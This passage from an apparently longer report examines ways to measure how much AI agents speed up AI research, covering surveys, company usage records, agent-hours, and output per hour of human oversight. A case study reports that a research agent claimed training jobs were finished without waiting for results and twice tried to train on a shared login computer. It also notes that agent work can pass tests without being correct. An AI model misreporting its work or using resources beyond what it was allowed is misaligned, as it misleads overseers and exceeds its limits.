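That problem largely disappears if everyone keeps their agents and the experiment randomly assigns how much time a person can spend on each task. One task might get ten minutes, another an hour and a third four hours. Graders who don't know the limits then judge the results. This estimates how much an extra hour of human attention adds to an agent's work. If the results after ten minutes are as good as those after four hours, closer supervision adds nothing on tasks of that kind.

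This design can't show how much AI speeds up research, because nobody in the experiment works without it. People may also start withholding different tasks, those they wouldn't trust to an agent with ten minutes of supervision. But of the three designs, it should remain practical the longest, because it doesn't require anyone to give up AI.

### Speed and value in METR's survey

Surveys avoid most of these difficulties because nobody has to change how they work. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, notes that self-reports are the most common evidence on developers' productivity. AI companies can also easily repeat surveys internally whenever they have a new model.

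Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The median reported gain was 3x in speed but between 1.4x and 2x in value, depending on the question.

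Task substitution would produce such a gap. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI has no effect on the rest of the week, the average speedup is still 3.9x, but the website may hardly matter to the academic's research. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

METR asked about value in three ways. People estimated how many months they would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month". They also imagined their team having to replace them with "people just like you (same skills, same knowledge)" who had no access to AI, and answered "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" Finally, they estimated what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI, which should have been roughly the reciprocal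 of their answer in months.

The fractions disagreed noticeably with the answers in months. METR expected the number of copies to be larger than the gain in months, because extra people add less than extra speed. If λ is 0.5, for example, working twice as fast is worth four copies. But the respondents didn't clearly give larger numbers for copies. Many of them may have reported the same general impression of how much AI helps whatever the question was, in which case their answers can't separate serial from parallel labour acceleration.

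METR examined the seven people who reported gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could check, and METR is confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly suspects that they were more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may instead have overcorrected.

The sample is also far from representative. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had stronger or more unusual views about AI than those who did not. METR paid about 70 per cent of the participants an average of $200 each.

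Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3x in March 2025, about the gain in speed that the developers in the first trial had expected when AI was in fact slowing them down. Respondents put the gain at 2x in March 2026 and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. METR hopes to survey them again, which would at least show whether their predictions match what they later report.

### Anthropic's polls

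Anthropic's figures are higher. In March 2026, it polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet released. They estimated how much more they produced with it than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4x. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the biases involved, but it finds the overall picture plausible.

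The condition about projects should exclude some low-value work, but not all of it, because a researcher can stay on the same project and fill it with charts and tools that nobody would have built by hand. METR has raised a similar objection to Anthropic's estimates of economy-wide productivity. Claude might make translating one paragraph five times faster without making all of a translator's work five times faster, because people bring it the paragraphs it translates well.

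In April, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's criticism of the 4x figure. Anthropic had then released almost nothing about the poll, not even the question. Respondents might have meant that their current tasks would take them four times as long without AI, or they might have meant a serial labour acceleration of 4x, which is a much stronger claim. If Greenblatt believed the stronger claim, he would cut his median forecast for the automation of coding from four years away to 1.3.

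Greenblatt guessed that the speedup was about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering alone, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. He would prefer to survey people who understand the different definitions and have thought about them in detail, even if they aren't typical employees. METR would rather ask managers, or people whose job is to study productivity. Both would give up a representative sample in the hope of better judgement, which seems right when typical respondents can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

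As far as METR knows, the 2025 trial is the only study that compares what people believed with what an experiment measured for the same people and the same quantity. Developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's 4x by 1.5 would give about 2.7x, but nobody knows whether the error stays the same size with better tools and different work.

Greenblatt's guess may have been too low. His formula converts a 1.55x serial labour acceleration into overall AI progress that is about 1.2 times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, whereas METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled by October. But Anthropic's models improved in between, so the guess could still have been right in April.

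By October, the average speedup reported in the polls was about 12x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the polls as informal Slack votes in which employees used emoji to show how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The October figure is an average, whereas the 4x from March is a median, and a few very high answers can raise an average a lot. For example, nine answers of 5x and one of 75x average 12x. The increase from 4x to 12x is therefore a poor measure of how much the models improved.

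Even if the 12x figure were a true serial labour acceleration, overall progress on Anthropic's models would be only about three times as fast as before, according to Greenblatt's formula. The polls are consistent with METR's estimate of a doubled pace but are only weak evidence for it.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent therefore had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45 per cent.

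The survey's framing may also have pushed people towards low answers. The question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", and the introduction said that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify, and reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no.

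METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, and it agreed, based on other evidence, that the model posed very little risk of this kind. But it concluded that the survey provided little evidence for this. It recommended using neutral wording, surveying more people, and either adding a "very unlikely" option or letting respondents give any percentage.

### Reporting on work that nobody watched

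The developers in the 2025 trial had followed the work closely and still misjudged what AI had contributed. A researcher whose agents work overnight knows even less, because they see the results but not the failed attempts, shortcuts or undetected errors. Better-worded survey questions can't supply that knowledge. Managers may be better judges of what a result is worth, but they are usually even further from the work.

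Adding up individual answers also becomes unreliable. Suppose an agent decides by itself to test whether removing near-duplicates from the training data improves a model, and three researchers then use the filtered data. Each could reasonably include the benefit in their own gain, and the company would then count it three times. If the agent finds that the filter doesn't help and another agent drops the idea, the company saves some computing, but no employee has a gain to report.

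METR's question about copies works for a researcher who directs their own agents, because the agents' output would stop if the researcher left. But agents that take their instructions from other agents would keep working, so replacing one researcher with copies who have no AI doesn't measure what those agents contribute. METR acknowledges that even a perfect measure of individual gains would leave out what AI contributes to research autonomously.

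People can still report whether they read a result, how long they spent checking it and whether it changed their plans. A company can compare these answers with its records. The answers are a good way to find out which agent work people use, but not whether that work was correct.

To gauge the value of AI as a whole, METR asked survey respondents how much of their salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29 per cent. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit goes to employers. It has suggested that a future survey might take the tools away from some participants for a month, and might also ask employers how much compensation they would want for losing them. A company could run a similar test on agents that have no regular user by switching off a random selection of them for a month, then comparing progress on the projects those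 agents served with progress on the other projects.

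## What company records of agent use show

Agents leave a transcript of every instruction, command and result, so a company can study their work without relying on what its staff remember or believe. METR, OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures from their own records. These figures are good evidence of how much work agents do, but only weak evidence of its value.

### Time savings in METR's transcripts

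METR studied seven staff members' Claude Code transcripts and found time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13. To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, it used one model to condense each transcript and another to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful part of the output. Abandoned work, setting up agents and fixing their trivial mistakes counted as zero time in this estimate.

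METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four people made 26 of them for their own sessions, and one person made the other eight from the resulting code changes and issues. The judge's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ones on a logarithmic scale, higher than the 0.67 that Anthropic found for developers' forecasts. But Anthropic compared forecasts with recorded times, while METR compared its judge with people's guesses about work they never did by hand, so the judge could agree closely with METR's staff and still be wrong.

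METR calls the factors a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity, partly because the judge usually gave longer times than the humans did. The judge looked at each transcript separately, so it could credit work that the user later undid, or miss that two sessions were attempts at the same task. Its times were also for an imaginary generalist engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do tasks they specialise in and would have finished them sooner. When METR asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks, every answer was below the judge's figure.

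Even if the judge had estimated unaided time perfectly, the result would have overstated the gain, because people use agents where they expect them to help and for some work they would not otherwise have done. In METR's small sample of code changes, this substituted work made up about 47 per cent of the estimated unaided time. If it had no value, a factor of 5 would fall to about 2.7. The estimate is only a "soft" upper bound because the transcripts leave out other AI tools, which might have helped some people even more, though METR doubts this was true of its staff.

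The factor rose as more agents ran at once. The agent counts in the table below include subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts by itself. The last column shows the factor divided by the number of agents.

| Staff member | Agents running on average | Time savings factor | Factor per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.74 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| B | 1.57 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| C | 1.48 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| D | 1.25 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
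| E | 1.29 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| F | 1.38 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| G | 1.07 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Concurrency can't be the whole explanation, because A ran 2.6 times as many agents as G but had a factor 5.5 times as high. A also wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which let some agents run unattended for one to three hours or more. If agents had run only while their user was active, the last column would give the hours of human work that each agent-hour replaced. Any time they ran while the user was inactive makes the true number lower.

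A's most extreme session had a factor of 196. In it, A sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, which the judge estimated would have taken a person 785 minutes. Few people would spend 13 hours on such a comparison by hand. A also used a technique that repeatedly feeds an agent the same instructions until it finishes, and METR warns that such an agent can keep running without doing real work.

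### Running time and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI published records from its whole research organisation in September 2026. Until June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour day and notes that it doesn't mean one AI did three days' research in a day. The agent total includes subagents, and the human total includes managers and infrastructure staff, because OpenAI calls everyone in the organisation a researcher.

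The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at API prices, which are what an outside customer would pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The average must be at least $940, because the top tenth contribute at least $700 of it and the next 40 per cent at least $240. With use this uneven, we can probably learn little about a typical researcher from the 3.1 agent-workdays. Heavy users can run many agents. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that by June, staff at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 agent-hours a day with Codex, the company's coding agent.

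More researchers were also running at least four agents at once. But OpenAI uses each researcher's daily peak and includes subagents, so a researcher whose single agent briefly starts three subagents is counted. Daily peaks help show how working habits change, but average concurrency, which METR used, is a closer measure of the amount of work.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI notes that Codex use rose as well, but also that its available computing had grown significantly. More computing would let people run more experiments even without agents, so the increase doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

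Some of the best evidence that the agents' work was useful is anecdotal. OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Task substitution can't easily explain these declines, because researchers had wanted the help enough to ask a colleague for it.

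OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, by type of research work. It used a list of tasks from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. O*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. Economists use it to study automation, but its descriptions of computer research are too broad to track what AI is taking over. One of them is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

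Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It split up tasks whose parts might be automated at very different times. It also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (no use) to 5 (AI does the work end to end with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which the list would miss.

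OpenAI found that agents used more tokens in every category in August than in January. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January and kept growing, while technical help and monitoring of training runs also rose noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote.

That fits with OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities. But planning would account for a small share of tokens even if agents did most of it. An agent might need three sentences to recommend abandoning a line of research and hundreds of thousands of tokens to write the code for the next one. OpenAI could better measure who does the planning by sampling decisions and checking who proposed them.

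### Code and task shares at Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its engineers now produce 8 times as much code as before, but the company describes the comparison in two ways. The introduction to *When AI builds itself* compares engineers' average output per quarter with 2021–2025. The body compares the typical engineer's output per day in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, and adds that output was constant from 2021 to 2024 and rose in 2025.

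The choice of baseline years makes only a modest difference. If output climbed steadily during 2025 from its old level to 2.5 times that level, including 2025 would raise the baseline by about 15 per cent, so 8 times the longer baseline would be about 9 times the 2024 level. The choice between average and typical engineers could matter more if a few people merge very large amounts of code.

Anthropic itself thinks 8x almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and Kwa inferred a gain of about 2.5x from that figure. METR's transcripts are another reason for caution, because for one staff member, the number of lines committed each day explained only about 46 per cent of the variation in the judge's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI.

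Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given figures of 90 per cent or more, which include scripts and experimental code that never reaches the main codebase. If total output is 8 times its old level and Claude writes 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent is 1.6 times what engineers used to produce, though they are unlikely to be typing more than before. Anthropic explains that this remainder includes some of Claude's code that it can't trace, as well as files that other software generates automatically.

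Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would speed up by less than 2x, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. If an engineer writes the same amount of code as before and an agent adds nine times as much, AI has written 90 per cent of the code, even if nobody needs what it added.

Anthropic has since introduced a measure that covers research as well as code. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on Epoch AI's scale.

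By August 2026, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means level 4 on the scale, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Over 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none was fully autonomous. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish these measures regularly.

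The rise since February is striking, but a threshold can exaggerate steady progress. If agents improve slightly on many tasks that were just below level 4, the share of tasks that Claude leads jumps. The index also relies on a model to judge work by models from the same family, so Anthropic should have people independently rate a random sample of the tasks.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's records are hard to compare because OpenAI mainly reports agent running time, while Anthropic mainly reports code output and the share of work that Claude leads. CSET notes that outsiders rely almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases for what they know about automation in AI R&D.

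### Running time, tokens, computing and human time

Four quantities in these records are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent runs the near-duplicates experiment, which would take a person eight hours of attention. The agent works for an hour on the code and the write-up, and waits six hours while two small models train, each on four GPUs (the chips used to train models). The records might look like this, with invented figures for the tokens.

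| Quantity | In this experiment | What can increase it without improving the result |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 7 agent-hours | Waiting for chips |
| Tokens | 2 million, costing $4 | Reading the same files repeatedly |
| Computing for the experiment | 48 GPU-hours | Inefficient training code |
| Human time without AI | 8 hours | Making the output longer than necessary |

The amount of human work each agent-hour replaces depends heavily on whether a company counts waiting as running time. It is 1.1 hours if the company counts waiting, and eight if it counts only the hour in which the agent was active. A company that changed its rule would therefore appear to have much better or worse agents, even if the agents themselves had not changed.

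The cost of tokens also depends on the model. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates software teams and assumes that an agent reads two million tokens and writes 40,000 to build one feature. Those tokens cost between $2.28 and $7.60, depending on which of three Claude models the agent uses. Researchers who switch to a more expensive model could triple their spending without using more tokens.

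Records of total computing use can fail to show large changes in what researchers are doing. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run experiments with Astra, a new model. In the following week, computing for Astra-class experiments fell by 59 per cent in the training workloads OpenAI examined, but other experiments took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Total use barely changed, although many researchers could no longer run the experiments they would have chosen.

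The time a task would have taken a person comes closest to measuring output, and OpenAI tracks it separately from the agent's running time. By May 2026, 70 per cent of Codex users in one of its analyses had made a request that would take a person more than an hour. This figure reflects what people ask agents to attempt, but it doesn't show how many requests succeeded or whether anyone needed the results.

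### Does more use mean better results?

An experiment in late 2026 directly compared AI agents' resource use with the quality of their results. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents the same base model, which could continue text but had not learned to act as an assistant. Each agent ran on a different frontier model and had up to six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 of credit for its own model calls to turn the base model into a good assistant. The agents chose the data and wrote the training code. People then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and the researchers tested the assistants on benchmarks.

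Agents that used more computing did not produce better assistants. The rank correlation between GPU-hours and human ratings, adjusted for answer length and formatting, was −0.21. The correlation between GPU-hours and progress on the benchmarks was −0.01. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. With only ten agents, any value between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance.

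The same check can be done for other kinds of use, using the published results for each agent. Spending on model calls has a rank correlation of about 0.3 with human ratings. For the number of GPU jobs, the closest equivalent to OpenAI's count of experiments, the correlation is 0.04. Neither correlation is distinguishable from chance.

Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after half a day and 19 GPU-hours, when the assistant it was training answered 59 of the 60 questions in Gemini's own test correctly. People preferred that assistant to the ones trained by Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which each used about 1,000 GPU-hours. Using fewer GPU-hours can also be a sign of better engineering. GLM-5.3 replaced a standard training program with its own, which ran about seven times faster, so the same training would need about a seventh of the GPU-hours.

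Extra computing may still be useful. The agents differed in ability and decided for themselves how much to use, so a weaker agent may have used more because its early attempts failed. To measure the effect of extra computing, Huang and colleagues would have needed to give the same agent different budgets at random. Company records have a similar problem. Different people and agents choose how much computing to use, so a company can't assume that its heaviest users produce the most.

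Running time was also a poor guide to useful work. Muse Spark 1.3 submitted its final assistant at hour 56 and then worked until the deadline at hour 144 without replacing it. GPT-6 Astra, whose assistant people rated highest of the ten, submitted it at hour 43 and kept working for at least another 85 hours. On a strict reading, those later hours weren't useful agent-hours, but an attempt that fails to beat the current best can still help someone decide to stop. A company needs a rule for such cases, and a sensible one is to count a negative result as used if it changed or settled a decision.

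Herbold similarly concludes that token use is a poor indicator of productivity, based on a simulation of 432 scenarios. The scenarios differ in the ability and cost of developers and agents, the pace of the project and the cost of bugs. In each one, the program searches for the cheapest team that can deliver the required features. Agent spending is highest relative to developer spending when the agents are the least capable and cost ten times as much as the best ones. Teams with these agents are cheaper than human-only teams in 44 per cent of scenarios, compared with 99 per cent for teams with the most capable agents.

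This result partly follows from the assumptions, because Herbold deliberately made those agents extremely expensive. The model also describes ordinary software rather than AI research. The comparison is still a useful warning to companies that treat high spending as a sign of success. Nvidia's chief executive has said that an engineer paid $500,000 a year should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Over 230 working days, OpenAI's median researcher, at $600 a day, would use about $138,000 worth, and the one at the 90th percentile about $1.6 million. These figures don't show which of the two gets more out of the agents.

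Herbold recommends measuring the total cost per delivered feature, including the cost of bugs that reach users. AI research has no standard unit like a feature, but the cost of an agent's work should still include the cost of its errors. For example, if an agent's faulty data filter ruins a later training run, the cost of that run should be counted as part of the cost of the filter.

### From agent-hours to researcher-equivalents

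Agent-hours can be converted into researcher-equivalents if a company knows how many were useful, how much human work they replaced and what that work was worth:

*researcher-equivalents = agent-hours per day × share successful × share used × human hours replaced × relative value ÷ 8*

The share used is the fraction of successful work that somebody went on to use. Human hours replaced is the time a person would have needed to produce the output of one useful agent-hour. Relative value compares the value of an hour of that work with the value of an hour of the work an additional researcher would have done. Dividing by eight converts hours to workdays.

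At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, 100 researchers would have 2,480 agent-hours a day. The other inputs below are invented.

| Input | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours per day | 2,480 | 2,480 |
| Share successful | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share used | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Human hours replaced | 2 | 1 |
| Relative value | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Researcher-equivalents | 78 | 6 |

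In the favourable case, 1,042 of the agent-hours are useful and replace 2,083 hours of human work. That work is worth 625 hours of an additional researcher's time, or 78 workdays. In the unfavourable case, 496 useful agent-hours replace 496 human hours, which are worth about 50 hours of an additional researcher's time, or 6 workdays. Equating an agent-workday with a researcher's workday would have given 310 workdays.

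The results differ by a factor of nearly 13, although no input differs by more than a factor of 3. Both sets of inputs are plausible, so the 3.1 figure is consistent with agents nearly doubling the research staff or barely adding to it. Even 78 extra people would make research much less than twice as fast. If λ, the exponent that converts headcount into speed, is 0.5, they would have the same effect as everyone working 1.33 times faster.

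Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic corresponds to at least 270 extra people for a team of 100, assuming that λ is no higher than 0.7. Getting 270 from 2,480 agent-hours, with the other inputs at their favourable values, would require an hour of the replaced work to be worth slightly more than an hour of an additional researcher's time. That value seems too high if much of the work consists of tools that nobody would have built by hand. Anthropic's agents may run for more hours than OpenAI's or replace more human work per hour, or Kwa's estimate may be too high.

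### Which inputs a company could measure

Agent-hours are the easiest quantity to measure, since logs record when each agent starts and stops. A company only has to decide how to count waiting time and subagents, apply that rule consistently, and publish it.

Success is harder to measure, but companies already estimate it. Anthropic has used evidence such as passing tests or committed work to decide whether a coding session succeeded. In another analysis, which used Claude as the judge, it found a 76 per cent success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026. OpenAI measures success only for tasks whose outcome it can establish, which may leave out the research whose quality is hardest to judge. Work can also pass tests without being correct, and only careful checks of a sample can reveal how often this happens.

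The formula should use the share of agent-hours spent on tasks that succeed, rather than the share of tasks that succeed. Suppose six of ten tasks succeed after an hour each, while the other four fail after six hours each because the agents keep trying. The success rate per task is 60 per cent, but successful tasks account for only 6 of the 30 agent-hours, or 20 per cent. Using 0.6 instead of 0.2 would triple the estimated number of researcher-equivalents. The company can easily calculate the correct share from the same logs.

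A company can also trace much of what happens to successful work. For code, it can check whether an engineer merged the change, whether the code is still there a month later, and whether any experiment used it. For the near-duplicates filter, it can look for training runs that used the filtered data. Negative results are harder to trace, because somebody may read one and drop an idea without leaving a record. The company could find out by taking a sample of negative results and briefly asking the people who received them whether they dropped an idea as a result.

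A company has to estimate how much human time its agents replace, but it can improve the estimate by having people do a random sample of the tasks without AI. If individual estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, an average over 100 tasks should be accurate to within about 20 per cent. A larger sample doesn't remove errors in the same direction, and METR's judge usually overestimated the time. METR's figures imply that each agent-hour replaced up to 2 to 4 hours of human work, even counting failures as zero. The favourable case above assumes 1.2 hours, which may be too low.

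Relative value is the hardest input to measure and differs most between the two cases. Logs don't record it, but research leads could estimate it by comparing a random sample of agent results with an additional researcher's recent work, without knowing which was which, and judging how much each had helped their project. Their answers would be subjective but based on real results. The company should estimate value separately for each type of task, because the tasks that would have taken longest by hand may be worth the least. The comparison of 23 software tools is probably one of these, and multiplying the average hours by the average value would overstate what such work contributes.

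The formula also leaves out the time people spend on the agents. If each of the 100 researchers spends two hours a day instructing agents and checking their work, together they lose 25 workdays of other research every day. If that time is worth as much as an additional researcher's, the favourable case falls from 78 researcher-equivalents to 53, and the unfavourable case becomes a net loss of 19.

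## Output per hour of human oversight

As agents do more of the work, the time people spend instructing and checking them may become the scarcest input a company has. To measure how far it goes, a company can divide what the agents produce by the oversight hours:

*output per oversight hour = sound outputs ÷ hours people spend specifying, steering, checking, correcting and later cleaning up*

This ratio is the number of sound outputs, meaning correct and usable ones, per hour that people spend overseeing the agents. Unlike the time savings factor, it doesn't require anyone to guess how long the work would have taken by hand, but both measures grow without limit as human time approaches zero. If the ratio rises from 2 to 10, people are spending six minutes per sound output instead of 30, either because the agents need less help or because people have stopped looking for mistakes.

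### Which hours count

For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual coding agents and had them diagram how they supervised the agents. The diagrams shared seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, sending corrections, fixing things by hand, and updating the instruction files that guide later tasks.

All of these except waiting are oversight. While waiting, one developer planned another task, and that time counts towards the other task. Another developer watched YouTube. A log that runs from the first instruction to the final result would include both periods as oversight of the original task.

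A log of typed messages can undercount oversight. METR's ten-minute windows, for example, count only time when somebody types, so they would miss an hour spent reading code without replying. In a sample of 30 Reddit threads, Park and colleagues found 1,114 passages about supervising agents, and about a third of them concerned reviewing finished work, though counting passages doesn't show how many hours people spent on it.

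Oversight time should also include both planning and correcting. Some developers on Reddit described plans so thorough that the agent needed no follow-up. If a company counted only corrections, it would capture the time those plans saved but omit the time spent writing them. Time spent on instruction files should be spread over the tasks that use them.

The oversight time that is easiest to miss is the time people spend fixing an agent's work later. Suppose a researcher spends half an hour instructing an agent to test a filter that removes near-duplicate documents and reading the result. A month later, a colleague discovers that the filter also removes translated documents, and spends five and a half hours repairing it and rerunning the test. The finding took six hours of oversight in total, so to count them all, the company has to link the repair to the original task and revise its old figures.

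### How many agents one person can serve

If each task needs *r* hours of human attention, *H* hours are enough for at most *H/r* tasks. A researcher who has six hours a day for agents and spends half an hour on each task can oversee 12 tasks a day. Any further tasks have to wait or go without proper oversight. Using more agents or faster ones doesn't raise this limit.

The idea comes from research on robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring how much of a person's attention a robot takes up, and how many robots that person could therefore operate, which they called fan-out. In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested a simple equation for it:

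*fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time*

Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after an instruction, and interaction time is how long a person spends on the robot each time. If an AI agent works for four hours on each task and needs half an hour of attention, one person can keep eight agents busy. Over a six-hour day, those eight agents complete 12 tasks, or one for each half hour of the person's attention.

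Olsen and Wood had people, each with 18 robots, race to find targets in simulated mazes. When the robots stopped at obstacles, people kept an average of 1.5 active. With robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles, the average was 5.1, and it rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. A company that compares fan-out (the number of agents one person can keep active) between years therefore needs to compare similar tasks, or it may mistake easier work for better agents.

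Interaction time also grows with the number of robots, because people have to decide which one needs help and remember what it was doing. For one type of robot, the estimated effort per interaction was about 40 per cent higher when people kept 4.4 robots active than when they kept 1.8. Measuring *r* with one agent at a time therefore makes *H/r* higher than the real limit. Beyond some number, which Olsen and Wood call the fan-out plateau, extra robots add nothing, and they can do harm if they still need attention.

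Faster robots reduced fan-out in these experiments because they needed new instructions sooner. Similarly, if agents finish a four-hour task in one hour, the researcher above can keep only two agents busy instead of eight, but still completes 12 tasks a day. The number of agents running, including OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, is therefore a poor measure of output per hour of human oversight.

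Programmers still run only a few agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who often ran several coding agents, and eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. In an experiment with 16 developers, a tool for planning and monitoring parallel work raised the average peak number of agents running at once from 2.3 to 3.3, and developers completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

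A person who read all the code carefully could oversee far fewer agents. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a minute of an agent's writing would take 3.5 to 10 minutes to read. Someone running three agents could read everything only if each agent spent less than a tenth of its time writing code.

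### Average and marginal output

Output per hour of human oversight is an average, and it can be very different from marginal output, which is what one more hour of oversight would add. Suppose agents run 20 experiments overnight, and 15 would be sound without any review. A researcher spends an hour on the results and fixes one of the other five. The average is then 16 sound experiments per oversight hour, even though the hour of oversight added only one.

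An agent can also have low average output per hour of oversight but high marginal output. For example, it might spend a week repeating a mistake when a five-minute correction might rescue the project. The company needs the marginal figure to decide whether to provide more oversight, because the average only measures what it gets from the oversight it already provides. It could measure marginal output by randomly assigning how long people may spend overseeing each task. The assignment has to be random because people who choose for themselves usually spend longer on the tasks that go wrong.

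### Ten weeks with one research agent

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) recorded every intervention in a project that lasted about ten weeks. They asked an agent to design an image-recognition model without the mechanism that such models normally use to relate different parts of an image. The agent chose each experiment, wrote the code, interpreted the result, and kept a change only if accuracy improved. It tested about 100 ideas, using 2,400 GPU-hours.

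The record lists nine interventions, from the first brief to the decision to stop, which is less than one a week. This count understates the oversight, because Safdar and Saadeldin also spent one to two hours a day during active phases watching for malfunctions and unblocking the agent. If they did this on all 50 weekdays, that is 50 to 100 hours. Their success rates imply that the agent kept about 35 changes, so each kept change took roughly 1.4 to 2.9 hours of oversight, not counting the time spent writing and revising the brief.

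Some of that attention went to problems that only had to be fixed once. Early on, the agent would submit a training job and say it was finished without waiting for the result, and it twice tried to train a model on a shared login computer. A new instruction fixed the first problem, and a script that blocked training on the login computer fixed the second.

The gains were uneven. On the first set of images, the first change the agent kept produced about 80 per cent of the total improvement in accuracy. Progress later stalled, and the agent kept only six of the 29 ideas it tested, which added an average of just 0.17 percentage points each. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave it access to research papers, allowed it to change the model's code and told it to base its ideas on earlier work. Over the next 21 ideas, accuracy rose from 95.1 to 96.6 per cent, eliminating about 30 per cent of the remaining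 errors.

That one intervention may have been worth more than many hours of watching, though a log of oversight hours wouldn't show the difference. Its effect is uncertain because several things changed at once and there was no second run without it. No human researcher attempted the same problem, and Safdar and Saadeldin don't claim that the agent was cheaper than a human researcher.

The count of interventions also understates how much people shaped the research. The brief for the last phase gave five example directions, and the agent tried versions of all five. It repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should move to a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another small variation on the current one. The agent lacked direction, which passive monitoring doesn't provide.

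### What correction rates measure

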